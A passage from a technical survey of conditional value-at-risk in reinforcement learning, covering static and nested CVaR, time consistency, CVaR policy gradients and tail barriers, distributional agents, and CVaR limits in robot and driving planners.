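They prove that the method can overstate a policy's CVaR but never understate it. Overstating is the more dangerous error because it makes a policy look safer than it is. The method is always accurate for policies that ignore the risk level.

The method also does not always yield one policy that is optimal for every starting level. Godbout and Durand analyze a version of the counterexample with a third action. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there, so no policy that looks only at the state and the current level can be optimal for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest, but still see practical value in the method because risk levels have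 fixed bounds. How often the overstatement occurs in realistic problems is an open question.

### The case for each criterion

Static CVaR is easy to interpret, and a company that operates a thousand robots could estimate it from their records. Nested CVaR has no such interpretation, because it depends on when the agent learns the outcome as well as on the outcome itself. If a single random draw gives a 2% chance of a cost of 10, nested CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2. The gamble in the choice example produces the same distribution of costs in two stages, and its nested CVaR is 10. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes a similar objection, that the order in which rewards arrive can affect a nested measure.

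The main argument for nested CVaR is that static CVaR requires commitment. In the bottom row of Gagne and Dayan's grid, the precommitted agent takes a risk it would refuse if it had started there, to improve an average over runs that mostly went differently. Someone whose safety depends on the agent at that moment could reasonably object. Defenders of static CVaR can reply that the same person, asked before the start, would have preferred the plan with the lower CVaR. In practice, the commitment also fails if something resets the agent's risk level along the way, as a planner does when it starts afresh at every step with the same α.

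The criteria also differ in how they allow for errors in the agent's model of the world. Chow and colleagues proved that static CVaR equals the highest expected cost when an adversary can distort the transition probabilities, as long as the distortions along any run multiply to no more than 1/α. A large distortion at one step therefore leaves less room for distortion at others. They cite earlier work by Osogami showing that nested risk measures correspond to an adversary with a separate limit at each step. Nested measures are more appropriate if the model could be wrong everywhere at once, and they are easier to compute. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the static adversary's distortions can depend on the whole history and must satisfy constraints that link different states and times, which should make the optimization difficult.

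Neither criterion fully accounts for outcomes outside the tail. Suppose the agent in the choice example could also collect a rebate of 1 whenever nothing goes wrong. If it plans to gamble, the runs in which something goes wrong already fill the worst 10%, so the rebate doesn't change its static CVaR, and the agent has no reason to collect it. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) shows that several policies can share the optimal CVaR and proposes choosing the one with the best average. Even with nested measures, an optimal policy may be time inconsistent if some improvements leave the one-step measure unchanged, as *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) notes.

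### Recent work on time consistency

Shapiro and Li restate a theorem that the average and the maximum are the only coherent risk measures that depend just on the distribution of the total cost and give the same value whether applied once or at every step. CVaR has all these properties only at its two extremes, where it equals the average or the maximum.

If the risk measure doesn't have to be coherent, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* identifies another option, the entropic risk measure τ log E[exp(C/τ)], which has the same form as the tilted loss in supervised learning. Applying it at every step gives the same result as applying it once to the total cost, because the exponential turns a sum of costs into a product and an average of conditional averages is the overall average. But doubling every cost doesn't double the measured risk, so the choice of τ depends on the units of cost. Unlike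 α in CVaR, τ also has no direct interpretation as a fraction of runs.

Another approach keeps static CVaR and lets the level α vary. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a 2016 proof by Godin that, under technical conditions, a plan that minimizes static CVaR is consistent with a conditional CVaR whose α changes over time, as it does for the precommitted agent. The paper calls the sequence of α values non-trivial to derive, and instead compares a static agent with one that applies CVaR at every step.

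Shapiro and Li go further and start from the policy. For any policy that no alternative beats in every outcome, they construct one-step risk measures under which that policy is time consistent. For each alternative, they use only the outcomes where the given policy does at least as well as the alternative, and measure the risk of the difference between the two. The given policy then has a risk of zero, and no alternative has a lower risk.

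In the choice example, the gamble and the sure cost both meet this condition, because each has some probability of being the lower cost. The construction can therefore make either choice time consistent. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the chosen policy, and they leave solving the resulting problems numerically to future work. Their result shows that time consistency depends on how one measures risk at later stages, and that time consistency alone is little evidence that a policy is safe.

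## Policy gradients for CVaR

When a game or a robot has too many states for dynamic programming, policy-gradient methods are the usual alternative. They represent the policy with parameters θ, such as neural network weights, run the policy many times, and change θ in the direction that improves the results.

### From the average return to the tail

Such a policy gives each action a in state s a probability π_θ(a | s). For run i, with return R_i, let

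g_i = ∇ log π_θ(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π_θ(a₁ | s₁) + …,

with one term for each action in the run. Moving θ along g_i makes that run's actions more likely. The ordinary policy gradient is the average of (R_i − b) · g_i over all runs, where b is a constant called the baseline, often the average return. Runs that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. Since g_i averages to zero over all possible runs, the choice of b affects only the noise. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because θ doesn't affect them.

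Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent formula for CVaR. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy N times and sort the returns.
2. Take the return in position αN from the bottom as an estimate of q, the α-quantile.
3. Keep only the runs with returns of at most q.
4. Add up (R_i − q) · g_i over those runs, divide by αN, and move θ a small step in the resulting direction.

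Every factor R_i − q in the tail is zero or negative, so each tail run pushes down the probability of its own actions in proportion to how far its return fell below q. If ten runs have returns equal to the ten losses from the first section with their signs reversed, and α = 0.2, then q is −2. The run that returned −6 has a factor of −4, the run that returned −2 has a factor of zero, and the other eight are left out of the gradient.

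The formula follows from differentiating CVaR. If the return has density f, CVaR is 1/α times the integral of z · f(z) over all z up to q. A small change in θ changes the density below q and also moves q itself, by some amount dq, which adds q · f(q) · dq to the integral. But the probability below q must stay equal to α, so f(q) · dq must cancel the change in that probability. Substituting this gives

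change in CVaR = (1/α) · ∫ (z − q) · (change in f(z)) dz, over z ≤ q.

The baseline therefore has to be q. Without it, the algorithm would reinforce the worst runs if all returns were positive. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from leaving q out can be arbitrarily large.

Estimating q from a finite batch of N samples biases the gradient by O(1/√N). They proved that training still converges to a local optimum if the batch size keeps growing, even as slowly as (log i)⁴ after i steps. The proof assumes that returns vary continuously. For tasks with discrete rewards, they suggested adding a tiny amount of random noise to the return.

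They tested the method on Tetris, with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per step. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so a player could score more by waiting to clear several lines together. The CVaR policy had a lower average score but a higher CVaR than a policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient from the same starting point. It was less likely to build deep wells, which are narrow gaps that can earn many points when filled but raise the stack in the meantime. The policy depended only on the current state, although the best policy for static CVaR may also depend on the score so far and can be time inconsistent.

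### Twenty runs out of 400

At α = 0.05, 20 runs in a batch of 400 fall in the tail, and the run at the quantile has a factor of zero. At α = 0.01, only four runs fall in the tail. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved that drawing all 400 runs directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its original value, or a twentieth at α = 0.05.

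Importance sampling can recover some of the lost sample efficiency. In a second Tetris experiment, with α = 0.01 and 200 games per step, only two games fell in the tail each time, and importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast.

### Blindness to success

More data does not help if every run in the tail has the same return. Suppose a run returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and 40% of runs succeed. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of runs all return 0, so q is 0 and so is every shortfall in the tail. The algorithm discards the batch's successful runs, about 160 of them, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

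The objective itself is flat here because CVaR is 0 for every policy that fails at least 5% of the time. Raising the success rate from 40% to 41% doesn't change it. At a success rate of 96%, CVaR would be 0.2, but no small step from 40% increases it. Adding noise to the returns would satisfy the convergence proof's assumption, but the shortfalls would then be as small as the noise.

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst β fraction of its runs all have the same return. In the example, β is 0.6. They define blindness to success over a stretch of training as the event that, in every batch, the estimated α-quantile is no higher than the return at the barrier. Better runs then never reach the optimizer. Their theorem says that if β is greater than α, the probability of avoiding blindness over the next n steps is at most

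n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For a million steps with α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, this is less than one in ten million. The proof uses the fact that a batch can produce a gradient only if fewer than a fraction α of its runs are at the barrier, which is unlikely. Any other batch leaves the policy unchanged, so the probability is the same for the next batch. Larger batches make it even smaller.

The problem also arises in less artificial tasks. In their Guarded Maze, an agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short path crosses a zone where, with a probability of 20%, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The short path has the best average return, and a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. During training with the CVaR gradient, up to half of the runs in a batch took the long path, but none of them was ever among the worst 5%.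 In most training steps, all the runs in the tail had run out of time and returned −32.

### Lowering α gradually and sampling harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, starts with α = 1 (ordinary training on the average) and lowers α linearly to its target over the first 80% of training. They describe this schedule as a heuristic. In the 0-or-1 example, the gradient is nonzero as long as α is above the failure rate. At α = 0.7, the tail includes some successes, q is 1, and every failed run has a shortfall of 1. The policy must then reduce its failures faster than α falls, or the gradient will become zero again.

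Early training on the average can teach the agent a risky strategy, so CeSoR also makes the training conditions harder. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy under conditions drawn partly from the original distribution and partly from an adjustable one.
2. Find the runs with the lowest returns.
3. Shift the adjustable distribution toward the conditions in those runs.
4. Update the policy, weighting each run by how likely its conditions were originally compared with how often the sampler now draws them.

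In the maze, the sampler can change the guard's probability and average payment. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent learns. On average, exact weights would cancel the sampler's emphasis, so the extra caution early in training may come partly from clipping these weights to between 1/5 and 5.

Each method trained for 250 steps of 400 runs in the maze, with these results:

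| Training method | Result in the Guarded Maze |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Short path |
| CVaR gradient | Failed to learn the long path |
| CVaR gradient, harder conditions only | Failed to learn the long path |
| CVaR gradient, gradual α only | Short path |
| CeSoR (both) | Long path |

In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The car chooses an action 20 times per run and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of runs include an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, CeSoR lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with ordinary training. The plain CVaR gradient produced a worse CVaR than ordinary training. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the CeSoR policy kept five servers running and added more at peak times, while the policy trained with the plain CVaR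 gradient kept eight running at all times.

These results depend on control over the training conditions, which is feasible in a simulator and sometimes outside one, for example by choosing when a test car drives. The designer must choose which conditions to vary. The sampler then learns which settings are dangerous, but it can't produce a hazard that those conditions don't include.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

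A method that needs no such control comes from Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*. Their policy is

π(a | s) = w(s) · π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · πⁿ(a | s),

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. A separate algorithm trains πⁿ for the best average return on all the stored runs, including those outside the tail. By finding successful strategies, πⁿ can raise the returns in the tail and remove the barrier.

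Luo and colleagues tested the mixture at α = 0.1 in a simplified maze, where one square on the short path gives a very noisy reward. The CVaR gradient failed, while the mixture learned to take the safe path. But they had given the mixture the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance, so the comparison favored the mixture. In LunarLander, where a craft must land without crashing, they added noise to the reward for landing on the right. The mixture had a similar average return to ordinary training but landed on the left more often.

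They also used three simulated robots with a noisy region on one side, at α = 0.2. The policy trained with the CVaR gradient learned to balance a pendulum outside that region, but with the walking robots HalfCheetah and Ant, it stayed near the starting point. The mixture policy moved away from the noise. The later paper on quantile gradients, by the same first author, left out the walking robots because a policy can achieve high returns while wandering near the start. The robots' final positions are therefore weak evidence about which method handles risk better.

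The mixture assumes that caution is necessary only in some states, and that the risk-neutral action is also right in the others. This assumption holds for a car on an empty road, but it may not hold for a robot whose every movement carries some danger.

### Quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this to write the objective as

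(1 − ω) · CVaR_α + ω · (average VaR over levels between 0 and α),

which equals CVaR for any ω. The two terms lead to different training algorithms, though. VaR has an exact dynamic program over risk levels, so an agent can learn from individual steps in every run. For each state, a network predicts the quantiles of the remaining return. During a run, the agent keeps track of the level that corresponds to the return it still needs. An action gets positive credit if its chance of falling below the predicted quantile is smaller than that level.

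Because the combined objective is still CVaR, its true gradient also vanishes at a tail barrier. In the 0-or-1 example, no run can fall below a quantile of 0, so this rule would give every action the same credit. Any improvement must come from the algorithm's approximations. For instance, Luo and Delage define a smoothed version of the rule that gives more credit the further a run exceeds the quantile, which would favor success.

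They compared their method with the mixture and two other ways to learn from all runs. Predictive CVaR scales each reward by the predicted probability that the run will end in the tail. Return capping lowers each return above a fixed threshold to that threshold. In the 0-or-1 example, a threshold of 1 turns the objective into the success rate, which has no flat region. But the correct threshold is the α-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy, which is usually unknown before training.

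Every method updated its policy after 20 runs, so the tail held two runs in the maze (α = 0.1) and four in the other tasks (α = 0.2). The results over ten random seeds were as follows:

| Method | Maze | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR gradient | Failed | Slow to reach high returns | Slow, but avoided the noise |
| Predictive CVaR | Failed after early progress | Failed | High returns, but did not always avoid the noise |
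| Return capping | High returns, but not always the safe path | High returns, but less consistent in landing on the left | High returns, but did not always avoid the noise |
| Mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than the CVaR gradient | Faster than the CVaR gradient, slower than the rest |
| CVaR with quantile gradients | Safe path | Nearly always landed on the left; highest CVaR | High returns and avoided the noise |

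Quantile gradients did best in all three tasks and need neither control over the environment nor a known threshold. However, they rely on accurate quantile predictions, and whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point is an open question. Luo and Delage suggest reducing ω to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient and its convergence guarantee. All three tasks also have an obvious noisy region to avoid, so they provide little evidence about dangers that are harder to recognize.

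### CVaR as a constraint

A designer can instead optimize the average and set a limit on CVaR. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, a different paper from the one on risk levels, minimize the average of a total cost G while keeping the CVaR of a second cost J at or below a limit c. G might be a robot's energy use and J the damage it causes. Using the minimum formula for CVaR, they combine the two in a Lagrangian,

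E[G] + λ · { η + E[(J − η)₊]/α − c },

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of exceeding the limit. After each batch of runs, the algorithm makes three updates:

1. It moves η toward the level that a fraction α of the runs exceed.
2. It changes θ to lower the average of G + λ · (J − η)₊/α.
3. It raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above c and lowers it if it is below, but never to less than zero.

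Suppose α = 0.05, c = 10 and η = 8, and (J − η)₊ averages 0.2 over all runs. The estimated CVaR is 8 + 0.2/0.05 = 12, which is above the limit c, so λ rises and damage counts for more in the next policy update. The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that η adjusts fastest and λ slowest, and each update can treat the slower quantities as fixed. Chow and colleagues proved that the policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem, provided that some policy keeps CVaR strictly below the limit.

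A constraint is better when someone can state how much tail risk is acceptable, or when performance and harm have different units. In their advertising experiment, the limit came from a company's yearly revenue target. With a constraint, outcomes outside the tail still count toward the objective, whereas an agent that only maximizes CVaR may do nothing to improve them. Every run also contributes to the average of G, so a flat tail doesn't necessarily stop learning. Maximizing CVaR makes more sense if nobody can justify a particular limit, or if the aim is to make the worst outcomes as good as possible no matter how much the average worsens.

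The limit applies to the final policy. While λ is still rising, the agent may exceed the limit, which matters if it trains outside a simulator. Individual runs can also be far worse than c, because CVaR is an average. For an all-or-nothing failure such as a collision, a designer can limit the probability of failure directly. Chow and colleagues adapt their algorithms to such chance constraints.

### Directing evaluation runs toward the tail

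Measuring the CVaR of a finished policy has the same data problem as training one, since most complete runs never come near a failure. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, address this for systems that an evaluator can restart from any chosen state. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample every pair of state and action equally often in a small pilot.
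2. Fit a model of what happens next after each pair.
3. Use the model to calculate how much the result of one more sample from each pair would typically move the CVaR estimate. This is the pair's tail influence.
4. Spend most of the remaining budget in proportion to these influences, and estimate CVaR from the new samples.

If two pairs have influences 1 and 3, the second gets three quarters of the samples. With N samples in total, this allocation gives the estimate a variance of about (1 + 3)²/N = 16/N, compared with 20/N for an equal split.

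In CliffWalking, a grid task with a cliff, the method's mean squared error at α = 0.1 was 41% lower than when sampling pairs by how often the policy visits them, and 76% lower than when sampling complete runs. Results were mixed for six language models that answered a multiple-choice question and then reviewed their answer several times. For two of them, the method had a larger error than equal sampling because small pilots missed rare but important outcomes. Averaging its sample shares with visit-based ones fixed this and gave the lowest error for five of the six models. Bourigault and colleagues sampled from frozen distributions of the models' responses, so they did not test live systems.

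The method has no advantage over sampling for the average when failures are rarer than α. If 5% of runs fall short of the maximum return and α = 0.1, the tail contains all of those runs plus some that reach the maximum, so CVaR rises and falls with the average. An evaluator studying failures that occur once in 10,000 runs would need a much smaller α and a pilot large enough to include the steps that lead to them.

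## Agents that learn the whole distribution of returns

Quantile gradients need a network that predicts the quantiles of the remaining return. Distributional reinforcement learning provides such networks. Its agents learn the distribution of future return for each action instead of the mean. If the distributions are accurate, the agent can calculate the CVaR of any action's return.

### Learning quantiles one step at a time

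Let Z(s, a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy afterwards. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ · Z(S′, A′),

where R is the reward for this step, γ is the discount factor, S′ is the next state and A′ is the action the agent takes there. The symbol =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. Suppose γ = 1 and an action earns a reward of 1. Half the time it leads to a state with a remaining return of 5, and half the time to a state where the remaining return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The action's return is then 6 with probability ½, 1 with probability ¼ and 11 with probability ¼. An ordinary agent would learn only the mean, 6.

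Many agents describe the distribution by its quantiles. A fraction τ of returns lies below the quantile at level τ. To learn that quantile, the agent compares its estimate θ with a sampled return z, using the quantile regression loss:

- τ · (z − θ) if z is above θ
- (1 − τ) · (θ − z) if z is below θ

At τ = 0.1, an estimate θ that is too high adds nine times as much loss as one that is too low by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when a fraction τ of the samples lies below θ. For five equally likely returns of −10, 4, 6, 8 and 12, the average loss at τ = 0.1 is 1.4 if θ = −10 and 2.8 if θ = 4, so the estimate moves toward −10. A common variant, the quantile Huber loss, smooths the kink at z = θ.

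The agent doesn't have to finish a run to obtain z. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it makes three calculations:

1. It chooses an action a′ for s′.
2. It multiplies the predicted quantiles of Z(s′, a′) by γ and adds r.
3. It treats the results as samples of z and updates the quantiles of Z(s, a).

Any error in the predictions for s′ therefore spreads to the predictions for s.

### Choosing actions by their lower quantiles

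Suppose the five returns above belong to action A, while action B returns 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. The better action depends on α:

| Tail level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | −10 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the mean chooses A, and one that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.2 chooses B. B has the higher CVaR at every α below about 0.86.

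Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that takes a quantile level τ as an extra input and predicts that quantile of the return for each action. An earlier method, QR-DQN, learned only a fixed set of quantiles. To estimate CVaR at level α, the new agent averages the quantiles it predicts at levels drawn uniformly between 0 and α. Learning the distribution helped even without risk aversion. When the agent chose actions by their mean return, its median score on 57 Atari games was 218% of the human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, the algorithm it extends.

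Dabney and colleagues tested risk-averse versions of their agent on six of the games. These versions scored much higher than the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault, but the one using CVaR at α = 0.1 scored somewhat lower on Q*bert and Space Invaders. Dabney and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may help an agent stay alive longer, which often earns more points. But they scored every version by its average return, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lowest returns improved.

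In principle, a designer can change α after training. However, the learned returns are for the policy the agent was trained with, and a new α changes its later actions. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, criticize navigation systems that rely on hand-tuned settings or sensor signals to adjust α during use. They train with varied risk preferences and then optimize for the worst case over those preferences.

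### Why choosing by CVaR in each state can fail

Dabney and colleagues' agent, like Gagne and Dayan's fixed agent, uses the same α in every state and chooses the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) noted that convergence results for distributional agents covered only those that maximize the mean. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that the CVaR rule can miss both the best static CVaR and the best nested CVaR. Two earlier examples, both with α = 0.1, show how this happens.

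An agent that follows the rule chooses a sure loss of 5 over a gamble that loses 10 with a probability of 0.2, although the gamble has the better static CVaR. In Gagne and Dayan's example of four unlucky events, the agent takes the risky path because the path's return has a CVaR of almost 2, although the sure loss of 4 is better under nested CVaR. A designer therefore can't assume that the rule optimizes either static or nested CVaR.

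### Tracking the return still needed

Lim and Malik's correction is meant to optimize static CVaR. The agent keeps a threshold s, which starts at the α-quantile of the return predicted for its best first action. After a reward of r, the threshold becomes (s − r)/γ. The agent then chooses the action whose predicted return Z has the smallest expected shortfall below s, E[(s − Z)₊]. This follows Bäuerle and Ott's method of tracking the running cost, but the agent calculates the shortfalls from its learned distributions instead of learning separate values for every threshold.

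In the choice example, with costs counted as negative returns, an agent that expects to gamble predicts a return of −10 in 2% of runs and 0 in the rest, so s is 0. At the choice, the sure cost falls short of s by 5 and the gamble by an average of 2, so the agent gambles as planned. If the agent instead expects to accept the sure cost, s is −5. The sure cost then has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 1, so the agent can remain stuck with the worse plan.

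Lim and Malik proved that the optimal distributions are stable under their update given certain conditions, one of which is that the best policy depends only on the current state. They left open whether training always reaches those distributions. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) avoids this problem with a method that searches over a grid of starting values and has approximate guarantees for CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proves convergence from any starting point for a new formulation of static CVaR, but tests it only on problems small enough to store values in a table. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) extends distributional methods to static spectral risk measures, a family of weighted averages of quantiles that includes CVaR.

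In Lim and Malik's simplest test, the agent chooses three times between a reward averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a reward averaging 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Random variation partly averages out over three steps, so always choosing the reward with the higher average is the best fixed policy for any α above about 0.63. But the per-state rule ignores what the agent has already earned, so at the last decision it chooses the reward with the lower average whenever α is below about 0.83. The corrected method had a higher CVaR at every level Lim and Malik tested.

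Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices fitted to ten large US companies from 2005 to 2015. On real prices from 2016 to 2019, the corrected method had a higher CVaR than both the per-state rule and the risk-neutral agent, especially at low α. On Asterix, with α = 0.25, it also had the best CVaR overall across three training runs. The per-state rule had a lower mean and CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, although they caution that longer training might change this.

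### Errors in the learned tail

Both rules depend on accurate lower quantiles. If a network learns 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at a level of about 1.6%. The severity of a crash with a probability of 1% then doesn't affect the correct values of any of these quantiles, although the crash makes up a fifth of the true tail at α = 0.05. An implicit quantile network can predict lower levels, but it has few examples to learn from, because only about ten of every 1,000 sampled returns fall below the 1% quantile.

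*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) trains an agent to hedge options. When α is small, few of the randomly drawn quantile levels fall in the tail, so a controller adjusts the sampling to draw more there. In simulated markets, the complete system reduced tail losses while preserving typical performance. Drawing more tail levels makes the CVaR estimate less noisy, but the network still learns about extreme losses only from the outcomes in its training data.

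Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested learned distributions directly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, by restarting the games from saved states and simulating each of the agent's two highest-rated actions 2,000 times. Prasad looked for risk trade-offs, where each action is better than the other at some quantiles, and measured them as the average distance between matching quantiles minus the difference in means. For actions A and B above, the distances are 11, 2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 5.4, and the means differ by 1, so the trade-off is 4.4. When the trade-off is zero, CVaR never favors the action with the lower mean.

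Across 33 agents trained with three algorithms, the simulations refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the algorithm and game, and confirmed none. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every simulated run had the same return, but the agent still predicted a trade-off.

Prasad also looked at states with strong predicted trade-offs where the two actions actually differed in CVaR. The table shows how often QR-DQN's predictions identified the safer action at α = 0.1.

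| Game | Choosing by predicted CVaR | Choosing by predicted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% |

In Seaquest, an agent that ignored risk would have chosen the safer action more often. Prasad found no way to tell in advance which games would have useful predictions. Training on CVaR didn't fix the problem, and averaging five networks helped only a little. Rescaling the predictions avoided false trade-offs, but only by shrinking the predictions so much that the agent no longer predicted any real trade-offs.

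The same algorithm did very well in a corridor task where the agent repeatedly chose between a sure reward and a gamble with the same mean. Simulations confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs, and the agent's CVaR estimates identified the safer action at least 99% of the time. The MinAtar games apparently contain few real trade-offs of this size, so the strongest predictions there mostly reflect the agent's largest errors. Distributional agents can learn risks that are common and clearly visible, but their predicted differences in risk need checking against real outcomes before anyone relies on them.

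### Random outcomes and missing knowledge

An agent can be uncertain because outcomes are random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Rigter explains that more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose records of 1,000 drives show that one road has a 10% chance of a breakdown, while a new road has a breakdown rate of either zero or 20%, with equal probability. A single drive has a 10% chance of a breakdown on either road, so if a breakdown causes the same loss on both, the CVaR is the same. But 100 drives would bring about ten breakdowns on the old road, and either none or about 20 on the new one. Test drives on the new road would help to show which rate is correct.

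Dabney and colleagues point out that distributional reinforcement learning is meant to capture only the randomness in returns. If an action never led to a crash in the training data, the network may predict a narrow distribution of high returns, which makes the action look safe under CVaR. The danger is greatest in offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test actions for itself. Rigter notes that a policy trained on a model of such data can learn to exploit situations the data doesn't cover, where the model is wrong.

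*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that can take a safe detour or a shortcut through three hazardous squares. The shortcut is better on average but leads to a crash in about 27% of drives, consistent with a 10% risk in each square. At that risk, a dataset with five passes through each square has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of containing no crashes. An agent that applied CVaR to the estimated probabilities drove unsafely until the data contained enough evidence of the hazard. An agent that allowed for a set of plausible probabilities in each square never crashed. However, such a cautious agent will also avoid harmless shortcuts until it has enough data to rule out a danger.

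Another way to detect missing knowledge is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on different random subsets of a simulated car's experience at intersections without traffic lights. They measured missing knowledge by the spread of the five CVaR estimates at α = 0.25, and randomness by the average variance of returns within the tail. A safety filter that could override the car's actions became stricter as the combined uncertainty rose. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or another serious violation.

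| Agent | Ordinary traffic | Dense traffic, left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent maximizing average return | 21.1 | 35.3 |
| Ensemble without CVaR or a filter | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Ensemble with CVaR, no filter | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| Ensemble with CVaR and adaptive filter | 4.5 | 7.9 |

CVaR seems to have reduced violations even without the filter, although results for the ensemble without CVaR varied widely. A filter with fixed limits kept violations as low as the adaptive filter did, but the car then failed to make progress in more than 80% of runs.

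Disagreement between networks can't reveal every gap in what they have learned, because networks trained on similar data may all miss the same hazard. In ordinary traffic, even the best agent in the table committed a violation in about one of every 22 runs.

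## CVaR limits in robot planning and automated driving

Most robotics work uses CVaR to limit the plans a robot makes while it moves, which doesn't require training on CVaR. The robot predicts what could happen under each plan and avoids plans whose worst outcomes are too bad on average. The usual framework is model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner chooses a sequence of actions for the near future, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the robot's new state.

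### CVaR and the probability of a collision

A chance constraint is an alternative to a CVaR limit. It caps the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, such as the space around a pedestrian. Suppose two plans each enter the zone with 1% probability, the first by 0.1 m and the second by 2 m. A chance constraint treats them alike. If the loss is the depth of the intrusion, CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.1 m for the first plan and 2 m for the second, so a limit of 0.5 m allows the first and rules out the second. *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes* (Hakobyan and Yang, 2020) defines the loss this way.

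Other planners use a signed loss, which is negative when the robot stays clear of the zone. As Akella and colleagues explain, a chance constraint is then a limit on VaR. CVaR is never below VaR, so keeping CVaR at or below zero guarantees that the probability of entering the zone is at most α. But clearance in some tail outcomes can offset intrusions in others. Suppose a plan enters the zone by 2 m in the worst 1% of outcomes and clears it by 0.6 m in the next worst 4%. At α = 0.05, its CVaR is (0.01 · 2 − 0.04 · 0.6)/0.05 = −0.08 m, so it meets the limit. If the loss counts only the depth of intrusions, the same plan has a CVaR of 0.4 m.

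CVaR is also easier to compute with than a chance constraint. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) replaces a chance constraint with CVaR because the chance constraint made the optimization non-convex and intractable. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) calls CVaR a conservative surrogate for a chance constraint. Its driving planner penalizes the average of the largest sampled violations of the safety gap at ten moments in the plan. CVaR is conservative because it also rejects some plans that meet the chance constraint. With a signed loss and α = 0.01, both plans in the first example have a CVaR above zero, although neither enters the zone more than 1% of the time.

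### One planning cycle

Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2022), in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, added CVaR to path-integral control, a form of MPC that compares many random plans. Their planner for a small race car repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the car's current state.
2. Generate 1,024 candidate plans, each 30 time steps long, mostly by making random changes to the previous plan.
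3. Simulate each candidate without disturbances and calculate its cost, which is lower for progress along the track and higher for hitting obstacles or leaving the track.
4. Simulate each candidate another 300 times with random disturbances, and average the costs of the worst runs to get its CVaR.
5. If a candidate's CVaR is above the limit, add ten times that CVaR to its cost.
6. Average the candidates' controls, giving exponentially more weight to those with lower costs, and carry out the first action.

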